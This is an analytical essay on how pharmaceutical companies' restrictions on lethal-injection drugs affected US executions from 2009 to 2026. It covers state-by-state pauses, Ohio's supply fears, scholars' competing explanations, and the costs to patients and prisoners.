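American prisons executed 52 people in 2009, the year before thiopental ran short, and 20 in 2016, the year Pfizer announced its controls. Drug makers' restrictions explain some of that fall, but probably less than half. By 2025 the number had risen to 47.

### Executions since 2009

The figures up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) gives a total of 153 executions from 2022 to 20 November 2026. Subtracting the 2022 to 2025 figures leaves about 39 for 2026.

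| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | About 39 so far |

Covid-19 delayed many state executions in 2020 and 2021, and the federal government carried out 13 of the 28 that went ahead.

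Florida accounts for most of the rise in executions in 2025. It executed one person in 2024 and 19 in 2025, far above its previous annual record of eight, according to Michigan Public's *Executions nearly double in 2025 due to dramatic rise in Florida* (2025). Executions in the other states rose only from 24 to 28. On 19 November 2026, Florida broke its record again with its 20th execution of the year (Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026)). The rest of the country had executed about 19 people in 2026 by then.

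The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* explains that courts and prosecutors set execution dates in most states, but in Florida the governor alone signs death warrants. The centre's director, Robin Maher, blamed the rise in executions on the Trump administration's enthusiasm for them and on state officials who gave in to political pressure (Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026)). Florida has executed 39 people in less than two years, so it is not short of drugs. Because the state hides its suppliers, outsiders can't tell whether a drug maker's controls failed there or never covered the drugs Florida used.

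Nearly all executions are still by lethal injection. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, counted 317 injections among the 324 executions of the 2010s. Subtracting his running totals from the Death Penalty Information Center's gives 138 injections among the 149 executions between early 2020 and May 2026. Of the other 11, eight were by nitrogen and three by firing squad. The new methods matter a great deal in a few states but have replaced few injections nationally.

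### Which states stopped

Ten of the 27 states with the death penalty have not executed anyone for at least a decade, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Drug makers' restrictions don't explain most of these pauses. Oregon and Wyoming have nobody on death row, and Montana has two people. Kansas last executed anyone in 1965, and Kentucky's last execution was in 2008, before the drug shortage. Governors have halted executions in California, Oregon and Pennsylvania. The restrictions more plausibly contributed in Nevada, where Alvogen's lawsuit stopped an execution in 2018, and in Idaho, which had trouble buying drugs for years. But Idaho's attempted execution in 2024 failed because staff could not find a vein.

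Several other states paused executions and then resumed. South Carolina is the clearest case of a pause caused by the shortage, and it has executed seven people since it resumed. Louisiana went 15 years without an execution and resumed with nitrogen. Oklahoma and Arizona had drugs when they paused, Oklahoma for almost seven years and Arizona for nearly eight, after executions went badly wrong. Arkansas executed nobody for about a dozen years, then executed four people within eight days in April 2017, and has executed nobody since.

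A pause in executions can save a prisoner even if the state later resumes them. The Death Penalty Information Center and the political scientist Frank Baumgartner found that the most likely outcome of a death sentence is that a court overturns it and the prisoner gets a lesser sentence. A ten-year delay gives a prisoner ten more years for that to happen.

The shortage never stopped executions in Texas, which switched to compounded pentobarbital without a break and executed 120 people in the 2010s, all by lethal injection. Even so, its annual executions fell from 24 in 2009 to seven in 2016. The national total fell by 32 between those years, so more than half of the decline came from a state that always had execution drugs.

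### Why executions were already falling

Juries had been imposing far fewer death sentences, in Texas and elsewhere. Berger reports that courts across the country imposed more than 223 a year throughout the 1980s and 1990s, but only 85 in 2011 and 31 in 2016. Texas went from about 34 a year in the 1990s to two in 2015. Prisoners often spend more than a decade on appeals, so a drop in sentences after 2000 would reduce executions in the 2010s regardless of the drug supply.

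Executions had also nearly halved before the shortage, from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009. Courts delayed at least 40 executions between 2006 and 2008 while they considered challenges to lethal injection.

Some states abolished the death penalty. Lain (2013), in *Death Penalty Drugs*, argues that the shortage helped the case for abolition by making an expensive system even less productive. New Jersey, for example, had spent an estimated $253 million since 1982 without executing anyone. But of the six states she lists, New Jersey and New York abolished the death penalty in 2007 and New Mexico in 2009, before the shortage, and Illinois did so in early 2011, when the shortage had barely begun. The argument is more plausible for Connecticut in 2012 and Maryland in 2013, although Connecticut had executed only one person, a volunteer, in half a century.

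### Ohio's fear of losing other medicines

Ohio once executed people regularly but has not done so since July 2018. The halt began with a January 2019 ruling by a federal magistrate judge, who found that the state's midazolam protocol carried a great risk of suffering. The judge let Ohio keep the protocol because the prisoners had not shown that a better method was available, but Governor Mike DeWine postponed the next executions and told the prison department to find different drugs.

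On 31 July 2019, Governor Mike DeWine announced that Ohio could not buy execution drugs without putting patients at risk. Manufacturers had threatened to stop selling medicines to every state agency if they suspected that one was diverting drugs to executions (Death Penalty Information Center, *Ohio Governor Says State Cannot Obtain Lethal Injection Drugs*, 2019), and DeWine feared that a company would refuse to sell Ohio any of its drugs (Governing). He said that tens of thousands of people depended on the services that could suffer, including the health department, schools for blind and deaf children and local addiction clinics (WOSU, 2019). He also worried that companies would stop supplying Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (Ideastream Public Media, 2019). One legislator suggested that the state use fentanyl seized by the police for executions.

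The manufacturers had good reason to distrust even agencies that had nothing to do with prisons. Ohio bought execution drugs through its Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services without telling the sellers what the drugs were for. Lain quotes an email in which a prison official told colleagues to give that department's name and "not mention anything about corrections". After that, a manufacturer that refused only the prison department's orders could not be sure its drugs would stay out of executions.

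A prison can try another drug if a company bans only one product, but a threat to withhold the company's whole range creates a problem for every agency that buys medicine, and patients unconnected to the death penalty could suffer. Switching manufacturers doesn't help much, because most makers of usable drugs also sell ordinary medicines to the state and have their own bans. Pfizer put similar pressure on distributors. According to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*, a distributor that broke Pfizer's rules could lose the right to sell any of its medicines. Selling a few vials to a prison could therefore cost the distributor far more than it earned.

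It is less clear that the manufacturers would have cut off Ohio's supplies. They had been warning the state since at least 2015. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Hikma told the prisons director in 2016 that it might stop supplying the state, and that Ohio bought Hikma's midazolam for its executions anyway. No company is known to have retaliated. Refusing medicine to a school for deaf children would also have brought a manufacturer far worse publicity than having its sedative used in an execution. Unlike his predecessor, DeWine did not take the risk of losing supplies.

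Governor DeWine may have welcomed a reason to stop executions. He had co-sponsored Ohio's death penalty law as a state senator, but in June 2026 he called for abolition, saying that the penalty does not deter crime (Smyth and Aftoora-Orsagos, 2026, *Gov. Mike DeWine wants Ohio to abolish the death penalty*). In August he delayed more executions, including one set for two days after he leaves office in January 2027 (Donaldson, 2026, *More Ohio death row inmates see delayed execution dates under DeWine*). By November he was reviewing cases and planning to commute more sentences (Trau, 2026, *Ohio Gov. DeWine plans to commute more death sentences before leaving office*). The manufacturers' threat probably helps explain why he stopped executions in 2019, when he could present the decision as protecting patients, but it is a weaker explanation for the halt in 2026. If his successor wants to resume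 executions and still can't get the drugs, that will be better evidence of the manufacturers' power than DeWine's statements are.

### Who caused the shortage

Gibson and Lain give most of the credit to European governments. Before restricting the drugs, those governments had spent decades passing resolutions against the death penalty, refusing to extradite suspects who might face it, and sending briefs to the US Supreme Court, with almost no effect on executions. Gibson and Lain conclude that the market has replaced law as the main way foreign opinion limits American executions. A state that ignores resolutions still has to buy the drugs it injects. They also argue that European views spread from there into the American debate.

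Berger finds this too simple. He describes many people and institutions that hindered executions for their own reasons, mostly without coordinating: drug companies protecting their reputations, pension funds protecting their money, doctors following professional ethics, and federal regulators applying ordinary import rules. Prisoners' lawyers often avoided groups like Reprieve because they did not want a judge to think they were trying to sabotage the death penalty.

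A 2001 letter from Abbott, which then made thiopental, supports both accounts. It asked prisons not to use the drug in executions. Berger takes it as evidence that a drug company objected well before European governments got involved. But prisons kept using thiopental for another decade, until Italy stepped in. Abbott's objection appears to have been sincere, and it changed nothing because the company did not control who bought the drug.

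Berger thinks states also caused some of their own trouble. Several rushed into untested drug combinations, botched executions and then had to stop for years. He also suspects that officials in states with divided voters did not look very hard for drugs. Buying them would anger opponents of the death penalty and might lead to a botched execution, while blaming the shortage let officials support the death penalty without carrying it out. He points out that other states kept finding drugs. That is some evidence for his suspicion, but a pharmacist who secretly supplies Texas may not want a second customer, and Alabama asked about 30 pharmacies without success.

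Justice Samuel Alito blamed campaigners for the shortage and the suffering that followed. When the Supreme Court heard *Glossip*, he asked whether judges should tolerate a campaign that kept states from drugs that could kill with little or no pain. His argument has some merit because barbiturates are better than midazolam at keeping a person unconscious, campaigners helped make barbiturates hard to buy, and some states then used midazolam in executions that went horribly wrong.

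Still, those states could have waited, as South Carolina did, instead of using midazolam. Poorly placed needles also contributed to some of the failures, and would have done so with any drug. The older executions may also have been painful. Lain cites a national study from 2020 in which 84% of autopsies after lethal injections found acute pulmonary oedema, a rapid build-up of fluid in the lungs that can feel like drowning. But an autopsy can't establish whether the prisoner was awake to feel it.

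Purchasing records would settle much of this dispute by showing whether a state stopped executions because every plausible supplier refused to sell it drugs or because its own officials never asked. Internal papers could show whether the companies acted out of fear of European regulators, investors or bad publicity. To test Alito's claim, researchers would need to compare executions with thiopental, pentobarbital and midazolam, using execution logs, autopsies and tests of the drugs. Secrecy laws block access to most of the states' records, so each side can keep blaming the other.

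### Costs to patients and prisoners

Hospitals lost Hospira's thiopental for good. The propofol shortage that doctors feared in Missouri and the cut-off that DeWine feared in Ohio never happened, so hospitals were mostly put at risk rather than harmed. Prisons' stocks could also keep medicines from patients. In April 2020, when hospitals were short of sedatives and paralytics for Covid-19 patients on ventilators, doctors asked death-penalty states to hand over the drugs they held for executions.

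The restrictions also affected terminally ill people who chose assisted dying. In the American states that allow it, doctors used to prescribe pentobarbital or secobarbital, a related barbiturate, for the patient to drink. The drinkable form of pentobarbital became scarce and much more expensive in the years after Europe restricted exports, and many doctors turned to mixtures of cheaper drugs such as digoxin and morphine. The restrictions were only part of the problem, because the drug company Valeant also bought secobarbital and sharply raised its price in 2015.

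Prisoners were harmed most directly, since states that could not buy a factory-made drug often used something worse. Lain notes that Missouri bought from an Oklahoma compounding pharmacy that turned out to have 1,892 regulatory violations. Several Texas prisoners said they felt burning as compounded pentobarbital entered their veins. Texas has carried out dozens of executions with the compounded drug, so a few such cases don't prove that most batches were bad, but nobody outside the state can check. In November 2026, Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit even though his lawyers and a group of state lawmakers had asked for a delay over concerns about the drug's supplier (Death Penalty Information Center, *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers*, 2026).

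Nitrogen may be even worse. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's nitrogen protocol was cruel and unusual, and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, this was the first time a federal court had found a method of execution unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's current test. Alabama appealed, but also said it would execute Lee by lethal injection, so it needs drugs again.

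The shortage did not make every execution worse. Supply problems led Texas to switch to a protocol that uses only pentobarbital. Prisoners executed this way avoid the paralytic and the potassium chloride, which is an advantage if the drug is good and the needle is in the vein.

### What each company achieved for itself

Most of the companies only wanted prisons to stop using their products. They were not trying to end the death penalty, so a company could succeed even if an execution went ahead with someone else's drug.

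| Company and drug | Did a prison use it after the company objected? | What happened to executions |
|---|---|---|
| Lundbeck, pentobarbital | Yes, from old stock, for about two years | Texas and other states turned to compounding pharmacies |
| Fresenius Kabi, propofol | No | Missouri switched to compounded pentobarbital |
| Pfizer, vecuronium | Yes, in four executions | Arkansas carried them out and then stopped |
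| Fresenius Kabi, potassium chloride | Probably, in one execution | Nebraska executed Carey Dean Moore |
| Alvogen, midazolam | No | Nevada has not executed anyone since |

The companies' record is fairly good by their own standard. Pfizer's failure in Arkansas came within weeks of its announcement, before its wholesalers had much practice with the new rules. A company that keeps its product out of executions can truthfully tell investors and patients so, whether or not other companies do the same.

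Fresenius Kabi's success in Missouri delayed executions only briefly, since the state executed a man with pentobarbital the month after it dropped propofol. The shortage had more effect on executions where a state could find no substitute, as in South Carolina, or where the governor did not want to look for one, as in Ohio. Lain, who supports abolition, writes that lethal injection has "brought the death penalty to its knees". That was a reasonable description in 2021, when there were 11 executions, but not in 2025.

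Nevada is the closest example of drug companies stopping executions as well as the use of their products in them. During the Alvogen litigation, a lawyer for the state told the court that the death penalty would be "effectively dead" if companies could bring such suits. Nevada tried again in 2021 with drugs made by Hikma, which wrote to demand their return. The drugs expired before the state could use them.
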